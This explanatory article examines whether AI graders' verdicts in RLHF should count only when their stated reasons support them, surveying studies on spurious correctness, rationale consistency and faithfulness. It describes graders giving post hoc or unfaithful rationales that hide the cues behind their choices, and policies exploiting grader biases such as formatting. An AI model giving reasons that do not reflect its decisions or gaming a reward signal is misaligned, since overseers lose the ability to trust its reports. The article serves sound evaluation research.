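# Should an AI grader's verdict count only if its stated reasons support it?

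## What is an AI grader, and what would it mean for its reasons to count?

An AI grader, or AI judge, is a language model that evaluates answers, usually ones written by other language models. Given a question and one or more answers, it either picks the better of two or assigns a score. This choice or score is its verdict, and the reasons many graders write out beforehand are the rationale. Developers use graders because many tasks people give language models have no answer key. A simple program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't evaluate a letter of condolence, and human graders are slow and expensive.

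Graders are important in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers want to reward a model for good answers, but nobody can write down human preferences exactly enough for a computer to optimize for them. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers therefore use data about preferences as a stand-in.

These data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response people preferred. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of more than 40,000 pairs. Two different models answered each prompt. Three to five annotators then independently rated each pair on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified their ratings in 10 to 50 words. The team averaged the three ratings that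 agreed most closely into a label, but dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. Each human label is therefore a compromise among several people, who may have given similar ratings for different reasons.

Developers next train a reward model on such pairs. A traditional reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Training usually treats the probability that people prefer response A to response B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the numbers for the two responses and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the human labels.

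In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model being trained (called the policy) writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the kind of answer that scored well. The method is attractive because no person has to read any of these answers, but that is also its main risk.

A score alone doesn't show why a response received it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Align* that reducing many different human judgments to one score makes a reward model prone to rely on features such as length or formatting. A generative reward model compares the responses in prose and then gives its verdict. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used one for hard-to-verify tasks when it trained its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The verdict must still be converted into a number before it can be used for training. One method, the baseline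 in *RRC* (2026), uses the probability that the grader assigns to the word or letter naming the preferred response, so the policy receives that number but not the prose.

### One verdict, two sets of reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two graders reach the same verdict but agree on little else. A user asked for powerful ads for something called Tips, with the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, and added "count limit 100".

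Response A was four slogans, each ending in two hashtags. One began "Don't let stress win. Play your game in advance and enjoy the victory." None of them used the name Tips. Response B was three ads under a heading that gave their length as fewer than 100 characters. Each ad had a label, such as "Benefit-focused", and was built around the name, but the response left out the idea of playing in advance.

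The human verdict was for B. The researchers had a language model break the human explanation into four separate points:

- A omits the product name, and B includes it.
- A uses hashtags, which do not suit ads.
- A runs over 100 characters, and B stays under.
- B omits the "play in advance" idea.

The fourth point counts against the winner, as some points will in any honest account of a close choice.

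Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, graded the same pair. Both chose B, so both were fully correct on the usual measure. o3-mini's reasons included that B presents its ads as "Under 100 Characters" while A doesn't mention a count, that B's emoji add appeal, and that B separates its versions more clearly. None of these matches any of the four human points. o3's reasons were that A breaks the limit and B keeps to it, that A never mentions Tips, and that B lacks the "in advance" wording but does better on the major constraints. These match three of the four points, missing only the one about hashtags. The two models' reasons differed most on length, because o3-mini relied on a heading as proof while o3 addressed the length of the ads themselves.

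Wang, Liu and colleagues call o3-mini's pattern "deceptive alignment", but "right for the wrong reasons" describes it well enough. Elsewhere in AI safety, "deceptive alignment" usually means that a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, and a missed checklist is not evidence of that.

Even that description treats the human list as the standard, and that list is disputable. The user didn't say whether "count limit 100" meant characters or words. Every ad in Response A has fewer than twenty words, so the ads can break the limit only if it meant characters. In that case three of the four are too long, but all four fit without their hashtags. So when o3 made the same point about length as the human list, it was following one reasonable reading of an ambiguous request. Whether its reasons were good depends on what we want reasons to do.

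### Four meanings of "the reasons support the verdict"

An invented case helps distinguish the meanings. A user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A recommends ten minutes, while Response B recommends three in a warmer tone. People prefer A, and their recorded reason is that B's time is too short.

The scores of 0 and 3 out of 4 measure agreement with reference reasons, which people or a stronger model wrote for the same pair. Agreement can mislead in both directions. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, point out that a rationale may differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on unsupported claims. Suppose a grader picks A and writes that B's time is far too short because B recommends thirty seconds. The main point matches the human reason, but the evidence for it is false.

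That rationale is not sound, because a sound rationale makes only claims that are true of the answers. Real graders also give unsound rationales. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a grader compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. The grader called both factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human critic also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors, such as attributing the revolution mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI.

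Soundness alone is easy to satisfy. "Response A is brief and opens with the number of minutes" may be true of the egg answers, but it gives no reason to trust A's number. Much of o3-mini's rationale was similar: B's heading did promise fewer than 100 characters, and B did label its versions. Lai and colleagues give a starker example, in which a user writes that a presentation went terribly and the grader picks the kinder of two replies because it has a bulleted list. The reply does have a list, but the reference reason for preferring it was empathy.

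These rationales fall short on support, meaning that the stated reasons would not be enough to justify the verdict even if they were true. Reasons can support a verdict without being sound. Suppose the grader writes that B tells the reader to heat the egg in a microwave, where it could burst. That reason would be enough to justify the verdict if it were true, but B contains no such advice.

Sun and colleagues define support strictly. Each criterion, such as accuracy or clarity, has a weight. The verified claims in a rationale limit how far each criterion could favour one answer or the other, and anything the rationale leaves out stays open. The verdict is secure only if the chosen answer wins under every combination that remains possible. If the rationale doesn't mention accuracy, the answers' relative accuracy is treated as unknown, not as equal. A true remark about tone is therefore not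 enough to secure a verdict that the unexamined question of accuracy could reverse. For the same reason, they also score coverage, which is how many of the important differences between the answers a rationale addresses.

The remaining meaning, faithfulness, is whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. Suppose a grader always picks whichever answer comes first. If it writes "I chose A because it came first", the rationale is faithful and true, but it doesn't support the verdict. If the same grader writes that three minutes would leave the yolk runny, the rationale agrees with the human reason, is true, and justifies the choice. But it is unfaithful, because the grader would have picked B if B had come first, and a reader couldn't tell that from the text alone.

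So o3's 3 out of 4 does not show that o3 chose B because of the length and the name. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a model that gives a plausible rationale deserves credit for producing rationales, but not for identifying the source of a decision. Graders write their reasons first, but that does not settle whether the verdict rests on those reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models relied on hidden cues to reach an answer and left those cues out of their written reasoning. A reason given for a decision that was not actually based on it is called a post hoc rationalization.

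The literature does not use these words consistently. *C2-Faith* (2026), for example, uses "faithfulness" to mean that a chain of reasoning supports its answer, which is support in the sense above. This difference matters in practice because a reader who has both answers can often judge soundness and support, but judging faithfulness requires evidence about how the grader behaves when something changes, such as the order of the answers.

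### What the verdict is for

How much these failures matter depends on how the verdict is used. A benchmark is a fixed set of pairs with known labels, and a grader's score is the share of labels it matches. Since the labels are already known, the score is useful as a forecast of how the grader will perform on other pairs. Bad reasons matter if they make that forecast less accurate, and they may well do so. Lai and colleagues compared two graders with nearly equal benchmark accuracy, one of which gave bad reasons for its correct verdicts more often. The policy they trained with that grader got worse, while the policy they trained with the other kept improving.

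Training the grader also relies on known labels, but here credit changes the grader. In the procedure that Wang, Wang and colleagues describe, the grader writes several judgments of the same pair, and each receives a reward. The algorithm compares each reward with the group average and applies the result equally to every word of the judgment, including the rationale. If the reward depends only on the verdict, which is called outcome-only training, a lucky guess reinforces whatever reasons came with it. Lucky guesses are common because a random choice between two answers is right half the time. They are less of a problem in mathematics, where there are so many possible answers that bad working seldom leads to the right one.

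The position changes again when developers use the finished grader to train another model, called the policy. The policy's new answers have no human labels, so nobody can tell which verdicts are correct, let alone which correct ones have bad reasons. The reasons may be the only thing left to check. Bad reasons also matter more in training because their effects accumulate. Preferring the kinder reply because of its bullet points does no harm once, but thousands of rewards given on that basis encourage the policy to use bullet points rather than write kinder replies.

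A verdict can also affect a person directly, as when a grader marks a student's essay or ranks a job application. The student may want to know what to improve or to contest the mark, so the reasons matter even apart from whether they help predict the verdict's accuracy. If the student deserved to fail but the grader invented the list of faults, the student will try to fix the wrong things. Discarding the verdict can also do more harm here than in a benchmark, where it removes one data point among thousands. A student with a correct pass may lose weeks waiting for a new mark.

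### A strict question and a weak one

The strict form of the question is whether a correct verdict should earn any credit when its reasons fail. A rule that gives such a verdict no credit is a gate. The weak form is whether better reasons should earn more credit while every correct verdict keeps some, and a rule that does this is a bonus. Researchers already train graders under both kinds of rule. Lai and colleagues use a gate, and Wang, Wang and colleagues use a bonus. Sun and colleagues rank every correct verdict above every incorrect one, and only then take the reasons into account.

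If a gate requires a grader's reasons to agree with the human list, o3-mini gets no credit for choosing Response B. Under a bonus, it gets some credit, though less than o3. If the gate required only that the reasons be sound, o3-mini might pass, since most of what it wrote about the two sets of ads was true. If the gate required the reasons to be faithful, o3 might fail too, but nobody could tell from its list of reasons whether they were faithful.

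"Credit" also means something different in each use. For a benchmark, it is a point in the score, and for a grader in training, it is a reward that shapes its later judgments. When the grader trains another model, credit is the verdict's influence on that model. For the student, it means that the mark stands.

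## How often is a grader right for the wrong reasons?

The choice between a gate and a bonus matters little if correct verdicts nearly always come with good reasons. Published estimates of the share of correct verdicts that lack good reasons run from under 2% to over 60%. Part of that range reflects real differences between graders. But the same model can also get very different figures in different studies, because each team chose its own reference reasons and its own rule for what counts as matching them.

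### Lucky verdicts

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested several models on pairs from HelpSteer3, the open collection of human preferences described earlier, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the models' critiques with those of the human annotators. Gemini's own critiques failed this comparison for 26.1% of its correct verdicts. The figure was 33.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small open model that its developers trained as a grader. The paper's introduction gives a range of 20% to 30%, but two of these three figures are higher.

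The team also had models solve problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics test set, and compared their working with correct solutions. Here, correct answers almost never came with invalid working.

The team attributes this to the number of possible answers. Suppose a model works out the right answer to half of its questions and guesses the rest. With two options, it guesses right half the time, so its accuracy is 75% and one in three of its correct answers is a lucky guess. With m equally likely options, the lucky share of correct answers is 1/(m + 1), which is one in five for four options and about one in a thousand if the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999.

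Developers who train models on mathematics already allow for this. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues, they usually remove multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Nobody can rewrite a grader's task this way, because the task is to choose between two responses.

Guessing may not explain the whole contrast, though. A mathematics problem has a settled solution, and competent people seldom disagree about whether a step is valid. But the annotators' short critiques will leave out some good points, and a grader that raises one of those gets no credit for it. Some of the failures may therefore be sound critiques that no annotator wrote. The comparison is also imperfect. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 39 to 46, depending on how it scored similarity.

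### Equal accuracy, unequal reasons

Lai and colleagues measured the problem in more models and called it spurious correctness. They report three numbers for each grader:

- Label accuracy is the share of all pairs on which the grader picks the response that the label prefers.
- Spurious correctness is the share of those correct verdicts whose rationale fails a check against the reference reasons.
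- The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the verdict is correct and the rationale passes.

The fidelity score is therefore label accuracy multiplied by one minus spurious correctness.

To check a rationale, Gemini 3 Pro reads the reference reasons and picks out the factors that decided the comparison, such as a factual error or a missed instruction. It then looks for those factors in the grader's rationale and passes or fails the rationale as a whole. A rationale fails if it misses the main factors, invents faults, or is too vague, for example if its only point is that one response is more detailed.

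Two graders can have nearly the same accuracy but differ widely in how often their correct verdicts come with matching reasons. RRM-32B, an open model trained to grade, has an accuracy of 74.7% on HelpSteer3, so it picks the preferred response in 747 of 1,000 pairs. Its spurious correctness is 59.0%, so the rationale fails in about 441 of those 747. The other 306 pairs have both a correct verdict and matching reasons, which gives a fidelity score of 30.6%. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model less than half as large, has an accuracy of 74.1%, but its spurious correctness is 40.0%, which gives a fidelity score of 44.5%. A developer who compared the two on accuracy alone would slightly prefer RRM-32B.

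The table breaks down Lai and colleagues' HelpSteer3 results for five graders. The first three columns are percentages of all pairs and add up to 100. The first column is the fidelity score.

| Grader | Right, reasons match | Right, reasons fail | Wrong | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 30.6 | 44.1 | 25.3 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.5 | 29.6 | 25.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 57.0 | 18.9 | 24.1 | 24.9 |
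| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.1 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.7 | 4.4 | 21.9 | 5.6 |

These figures allow a rough test of the guessing explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost never come with good critiques. If that also holds here, nearly every pair on which a grader missed the reference reasons is in the second or third column, and pure guessing would split those pairs evenly between the two columns.

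Qwen3-14B was right on about half of the pairs where it missed the reference reasons. RRM-32B was right on 64% of such pairs, which is too often for guessing. Either it relied on features that tend to accompany the preferred response, such as length or formatting, or it gave good reasons that the reference leaves out. Lai and colleagues favour the first explanation, which is more worrying for training.

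Stronger models in the study generally had lower rates of spurious correctness. Training a model specifically to grade did not guarantee good reasons. The two highest rates on HelpSteer3 came from specialised graders, RRM-32B and RM-R1-DS-32B (50.7%).

Lai and colleagues also conclude that letting a model reason at length before answering improves its stated reasons, and most of their comparisons support this. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5's spurious correctness fell from 20.5% in its chat version to 11.7% in its thinking version, and that of the small Qwen3-4B fell from 44.8% to 34.9%. But DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 24.9% to 29.5%, and it also got worse on the study's other two datasets. A developer would therefore have to test whether longer reasoning helps the particular model.

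### How many of the human reasons does a grader find?

A single pass or fail is a crude measure of a rationale that makes several points. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead measured the share of human reasons that a grader finds. They took 250 HelpSteer3 pairs from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and engineering, and multilingual tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on each pair into single points, as in the example of the Tips ads. The researchers kept only pairs with three to seven points, and the average was 4.4.

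Each grader lists its reasons in order of importance, up to a limit such as five, and then gives its verdict. A checker, Alibaba's Qwen3 Plus, scores how fully the grader's reasons cover the human ones. A full match earns 1, a partial match earns less, and a vague complaint earns 0. Each of the grader's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a broad remark such as "Response A ignores the instructions" can't earn credit several times.

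The score for a pair is the highest total credit that any such one-to-one matching gives, divided by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the grader covers one fully and another by half, it scores 1.5/4, or 0.375. The average over all pairs is called rationale consistency:

RC = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / H_k)

Here N is the number of pairs, S_k is the total credit on pair k, and H_k is the number of human reasons for that pair.

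Across 19 models, the highest rationale consistency was only about 0.4. Rationale consistency also differed widely between models with similar accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but scored well below it on rationale consistency.

Replacing the checker with a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed the scores. The ranking of models also stayed similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be an identical order. But the standard behind the scores could still be unfair, and two of the team's own examples show how a grader could get a low score without judging badly.

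In the first, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Three annotators preferred the second of two replies. The resulting list contained three faults in the first reply:

- It claimed without evidence that Geoffrey Howe, one of Thatcher's ministers, may have called himself "mesmerized" by her.
- It never squarely rejected the user's premise.
- It digressed into the difference between metaphorical and literal claims.

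One annotator's comment, as printed in the paper, makes only the first of these points. A grader that gave the same comment would score about one out of three, even though the annotator helped produce the list. Another annotator praised the winning reply for its accurate facts about Howe's career. That reason is not on the list because the researchers told GPT-5 to keep only criticisms, so a grader that gave it would get no credit for it.

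The other example compares two lists of moves for a video-game character. A grader correctly pointed out that the worse response had "novelists" instead of "movelist" and misspelled the character's name as "Valcia". It also praised the better response for including every required section, and the worse response did lack one. The grader still scored 0. The human list included the missing section, a wrongly named setting and inconsistent formatting, but the checker did not count general praise of one response as a criticism of the other.

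A perfect score is therefore not a realistic target, and people would probably fall short of it too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for graders, tests a related question by using a language model to infer the writer's verdict from the rationale alone. For rationales written by people, the inferred verdict matched the writer's own label only 82.7% of the time. Either people often give reasons that do not clearly support their choice, or the model sometimes misreads them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales did slightly better, at 86.9%.

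The same benchmark also estimates how much of the human reasoning a grader's rationale covers. The best grader on this measure, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 39.3 out of 100, very close to the 0.4 that Wang, Liu and colleagues reported using a different method. Yet only 70.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's rationales implied its own verdict, and at least one other grader did better on that measure. A verdict can also be wrong even when the rationale supports it. When graders disagreed with the human label, about two thirds of their rationales still implied the verdict they gave.

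### Why a strong grader can pass one test and score 0.4 on another

Gemini 3 Pro is among the strongest models in both larger studies. Lai and colleagues found that its reasons failed for only 5.6% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, while Wang, Liu and colleagues found that no model recovered much more than 40% of the human reasons. These results are compatible because the tests require different things.

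Lai and colleagues require a grader to name the main factor, while Wang, Liu and colleagues measure the share of all the human reasons that it names. If one of four human reasons decided the comparison, a grader that named only that reason could pass the first test and score 0.25 on the second.

The averages also cover different pairs. Spurious correctness is measured only on correct verdicts, whereas rationale consistency includes pairs the grader got wrong, where its reasons are likely to match poorly. If a grader with 78% accuracy scored zero on its wrong verdicts, an overall score of 0.4 would mean an average of about 0.51 on the correct ones.

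In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report both how many of the core reasons graders found and how many of the same graders' correct verdicts were spurious. They rebuilt a test from HelpSteer3 pairs on which the annotators agreed, and used Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max to list the reference reasons as differences between the responses and criteria for judging them. A grader told to use the same format, but given no further training, found 42.1% of the core reasons, yet only 27.6% of its correct verdicts counted as spurious.

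The failure rate also depends on what the grader's reasons are compared with. On HelpSteer3 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons failed the check for 26.1% of its correct verdicts in the study by Wang, Wang and colleagues, but for only 12.4% in the study by Lai and colleagues. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared its critiques with what the annotators had written, while Lai and colleagues used a single account that Gemini 3 Pro had composed from the annotators' comments. A tidy summary by a closely related model may be easier to match, though the two teams also used different rules for passing.

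Format has a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues trained their grader on worked examples in the required format, spurious correctness dropped from 27.6% to 10.8%. Accuracy also rose, from 68.2% to 74.5%, so the grader probably became better at judging. But another Qwen model had written the examples, so some of the improvement may come from learning to describe differences the way Qwen models do. A figure for spurious correctness therefore means little without knowing who wrote the reference and how closely the grader's reasons had to match it.

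### Reference reasons written after the verdict

Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference reasons and to check other models' rationales against them. Gemini 3 Pro also got the best score for its reasons on all three datasets. This is a good reason to look at how the reference reasons were produced, though it doesn't prove that the scores are biased.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the human annotators' comments into one judgment. Its instructions were to treat their observations as true and, where they disagreed, to side with whoever pointed to an objective error over someone with a preference about tone or style. The merged judgment is based on human reasons, but it may not match any one annotator's reasoning, and it gives more weight to errors than some annotators did.

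The other two datasets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, record which response is better but not why. For these, Gemini 3 Pro saw the correct label and then wrote an explanation for it. It was told to conclude that the labelled response had won and, if it found no important difference between the responses, to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justified the label.

These explanations are post hoc rationalizations. Someone chose a response, nobody recorded why, and a model later supplied reasons that fit the choice. These reasons may often be right, since many of the pairs contain an obvious error. But where the choice was close, the reference may be the kind of superficial remark that the test is supposed to catch. The test would then pass a grader that mentioned formatting and fail one that found a subtler difference in content. The checker's instructions don't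 warn of this problem, and they describe the reference as the work of a human expert.

On PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate than Qwen3-14B (62.7% against 65.2%), but only 1.6% of its correct verdicts counted as spurious, against 36.9% for Qwen3-14B. Out of 1,000 pairs, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 373 and right with failing reasons on only about 10. It seems implausible that a grader wrong this often would almost never be right by luck.

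Part of the answer may be that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong verdicts were not guesses. A strong model that disagrees with the label has usually found a reason to prefer the other response, and that reason may even be a good one. The rest may be circularity, because whenever Gemini 3 Pro agrees with the label, the test compares its reasons with reasons that Gemini 3 Pro also wrote for the same choice.

However, circularity can't explain the whole ranking. Gemini 3 Pro also led on HelpSteer3, where the reference draws on human comments. Models from other companies did well there too, with spurious correctness of 11.7% for the thinking version of GPT-5 and 12.5% for that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than those two, although one might expect it to benefit from being a Gemini model. So the broad gap between strong and weak graders is probably real, but the near-zero rates for Gemini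 3 Pro deserve much less trust.

Lai and colleagues compared the checker, Gemini 3 Pro, with people on only 53 cases, all of them correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3. Measured against the human judgments, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.90, which combines the share of its positive decisions that were right with the share of true positives it found. This suggests that it can identify whether two texts give the same reasons. It doesn't show that the reference reasons were good, or that Gemini 3 Pro applies the same standard to its own rationales. None of the cases came from the two datasets where it had written the reasons to fit the label.

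The researchers acknowledge that a pair can have several valid explanations, so a strict comparison could penalize a good one. They argue that this matters little in practice because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail the test. They think the models converge because the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective.

Convergence is some evidence for that view, but models can also agree because they share habits. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with human annotators who rated legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models' agreement with one another was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the human annotators' agreement was only 0.09. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the average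 human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The annotators disagreed too much for any grader to track their average closely, but the models' agreement clearly did not come from matching that average.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) found a milder version of this in comparisons of research ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, while human annotators did so 44% of the time. However, in most disagreements between people and models, one side chose a tie, and the two sides had opposite preferences in only about one comparison in ten. Both studies concern scores or verdicts, not reasons, but they show that models from different companies can agree with each other more than people do. Agreement between models therefore can't by itself establish that a model-written reference is correct.

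Two methods partly address this problem. When Chen and colleagues had a model write examples for training their graders, they hid the correct label until it had finished, then discarded the examples that reached the wrong verdict. This keeps the model from arguing towards a known answer, although an example that reaches the right verdict by luck can still get through. Sun and colleagues' test of support avoids the comparison with a reference.

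### Planting the right reason in advance

Researchers can also avoid the problem by deliberately creating the difference between two answers. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with questions in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics that already had correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o expanded each answer into a short explanation, then wrote a second version with one flaw: an invented fact, a reversed piece of logic, an exaggerated claim or an omitted qualification. Because the researchers knew which flaw made the second version worse, they did not need anyone to explain afterwards why it was labelled worse.

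In a test of seven graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the rationale for each correct verdict identified the relevant flaw. On 245 hard pairs, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale failed to do so ranged from 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, about what one would expect from four good rationales out of nine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also seems to have been a little too strict. It agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of a sample of 120 rationales, and in every disagreement it had rejected a rationale that the annotator accepted. The annotator could see its decisions, though, which may have raised the agreement.

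Li and colleagues also multiply the share of supported verdicts by accuracy, which gives the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a supporting rationale, the equivalent of a fidelity score. GPT-4o-mini scored only 20.3%. Three quarters of its correct verdicts had a supporting rationale, but it got few of the hard pairs right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.9%. GPT-4o-mini's score is low partly because the researchers chose only pairs that at least one of the seven graders had got wrong.

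Planted flaws make the right reason clear, but they also make the task simpler than most grading. Each pair has one decisive difference, whereas people who compare two letters or two advertisements often have to weigh several differences, some favoring one and some the other. A grader that reliably finds a single flaw may still give poor reasons when it has to weigh several differences.

These newer studies also don't measure spurious correctness in the strongest models of late 2026. The graders that Li and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters. The trend in Lai and colleagues' results suggests that the rate would be lower in the strongest models, but cheaper models will still do much of the grading, because training requires so many verdicts. Lai and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro too expensive to use as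 the checker during training, so they used the open model GPT-OSS-120B instead. When that model acted as a grader, its own reasons had failed in 37.9% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts.

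## How can one check whether reasons support a verdict?

Every failure rate in the last section depends on a checker, the model or procedure that evaluates a grader's rationale. One kind of checker compares the rationale with reference reasons for the same pair of answers. The other judges directly whether the rationale is sound and supports the verdict. Comparison is easier for a model, but it can reject good reasons that the reference lacks. Direct judgment can accept any good reason that the checker is able to recognize.

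### Matching a rationale with reference reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues tried both approaches on the 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. They asked three models to predict those labels. In the unaided version, a model read the conversation, both responses and the grader's critique, and scored the critique's accuracy from 0 to 1. In the matching version, it compared the critique with the human annotators' comments.

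The matching instructions tell the model to count only "key arguments", meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. If the human comments identify a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, that error is the only one that counts. A match must make the same point about the same response. The score combines two shares:

precision = matched arguments / key arguments in the critique

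recall = matched arguments / key arguments in the human comments

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the critique has three key arguments, the human comments have two, and one argument appears in both. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. When the team trains graders, a critique needs an F1 above 0.5 to pass, so this one would fail.

The table shows how many of the 49 labels each model predicted correctly. The last column uses recall alone and counts minor arguments too.

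| Checker | Unaided | Matching core arguments (F1) | Matching all arguments (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 (73%) | 45 (92%) | 46 (94%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 (49%) | 42 (86%) | 40 (82%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 (27%) | 36 (73%) | 37 (76%) |

When given the human comments to compare against, GPT-4o mini judged critiques as well as the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them. The likely reason is that a model with the comments only has to recognize that two texts make the same point. Without them, it has to work out for itself what is wrong with the two responses, which is the grader's own task.

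Reference texts help graders in a similar way. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI-written text, tested how often a grader ranked two pieces of writing the same way people did. On complete writing tasks, the grader agreed with people 92% of the time. Agreement fell to 72% when the grader had no scoring rubric and to 56% when it had no good reference text.

Still, the 49 cases probably exaggerate how badly unaided checkers do. Random guessing would get about half of the labels right, so a model that gets only 13 is not just guessing. Reversing every one of GPT-4o mini's answers would have given 36 correct predictions, as many as Gemini made. Perhaps GPT-4o mini accepted nearly every critique in a sample where most were bad. This was easy to do because its instructions were to judge whether a critique was accurate, with no mention that an accurate critique can be trivial. The matching instructions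 included ignoring minor points, so some of the gap may come from better instructions and not from the reference. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for Gemini's 92% runs from about 81% to 97%.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test at Netflix, where graders pass or fail short messages that tell viewers why a title is recommended to them. When a grader and a human rater both fail a message, a checker compares their reasons. On 300 such pairs, the checker agreed with trained raters 98.6% of the time about whether the reasons matched. But reasons are easy to match here, because the messages are short and each grader applies a single criterion, which leaves few possible reasons to fail a message.

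Open-ended comparisons are harder to check. Lai and colleagues tested how closely four open models reproduced Gemini 3 Pro's pass-or-fail decisions about rationales. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, had an F1 score of 0.91 on RewardBench 2 but only 0.84 on HelpSteer3, where the much smaller Qwen3-8B had 0.76. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that using a different matching model hardly changes the scores, but they compared averages over many pairs, in which a checker's errors can cancel out. A grader in training is rewarded or penalized for individual rationales, so each error matters.

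### Can two good judges have different reasons?

Two good judges can prefer the same answer for different valid reasons, and even a perfect matcher will fail whichever judge's reasons differ from the reference.

An example in Wang, Liu and colleagues' paper shows how this can happen. A user asked which season of the TV series *Continuum* had a plot about wiping people's minds for not paying their taxes. Three annotators favoured the first of two replies. One objected that the second reply invented a story about mysterious deaths, and another that it gave no source for linking the mind-wiping to debt collection. The third found the first reply concise and the second confusing.

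A grader that gave only the third annotator's reason would match just one of the four points on the merged list. It might do even worse under Lai and colleagues' method, because their instructions for merging comments put objective errors ahead of style. The grader could then fail even though one of the human experts gave the same reason.

Research on human annotation suggests that people often choose the same answer for different reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They sorted the annotators' explanations into eight kinds, such as those that rely on word meanings and those that rely on background knowledge. Where all four annotators chose the same label, their average agreement on the kind of reason was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in another,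 where 1 is complete agreement. In the second dataset, agreement was only slightly lower, at 0.54, on items where the four annotators had used three different labels. Annotators' habits also differed. One annotator in that dataset drew on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in only 16%.

Even one person can reach the same answer for different reasons. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators judged the same statements against a text and against an image. In 234 of 850 pairs of explanations, both the label and the reason stayed the same, while in 157 the label stayed the same but the reason changed. Because the evidence also changed, and the researchers chose items where the pattern of disagreement shifted, these numbers don't give a general rate. Both studies also concern short inference tasks. But two long answers usually differ in more ways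 than two sentences do, so graders should have more valid reasons to choose from.

Lai and colleagues' reply, as noted in the last section, is that strong models converge because the reasons are fairly objective. Their own results allow a test of it. If the reply is right, strong models' reasons should fail more often where human preferences are harder to predict. PPE-Preference is the hardest of the three datasets to predict, yet strong models' reasons failed less often there than on HelpSteer3:

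| Grader | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Accuracy, PPE | Reasons fail, HelpSteer3 | Reasons fail, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0 | 64.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 69.8 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9 | 68.7 | 12.5 | 8.7 |

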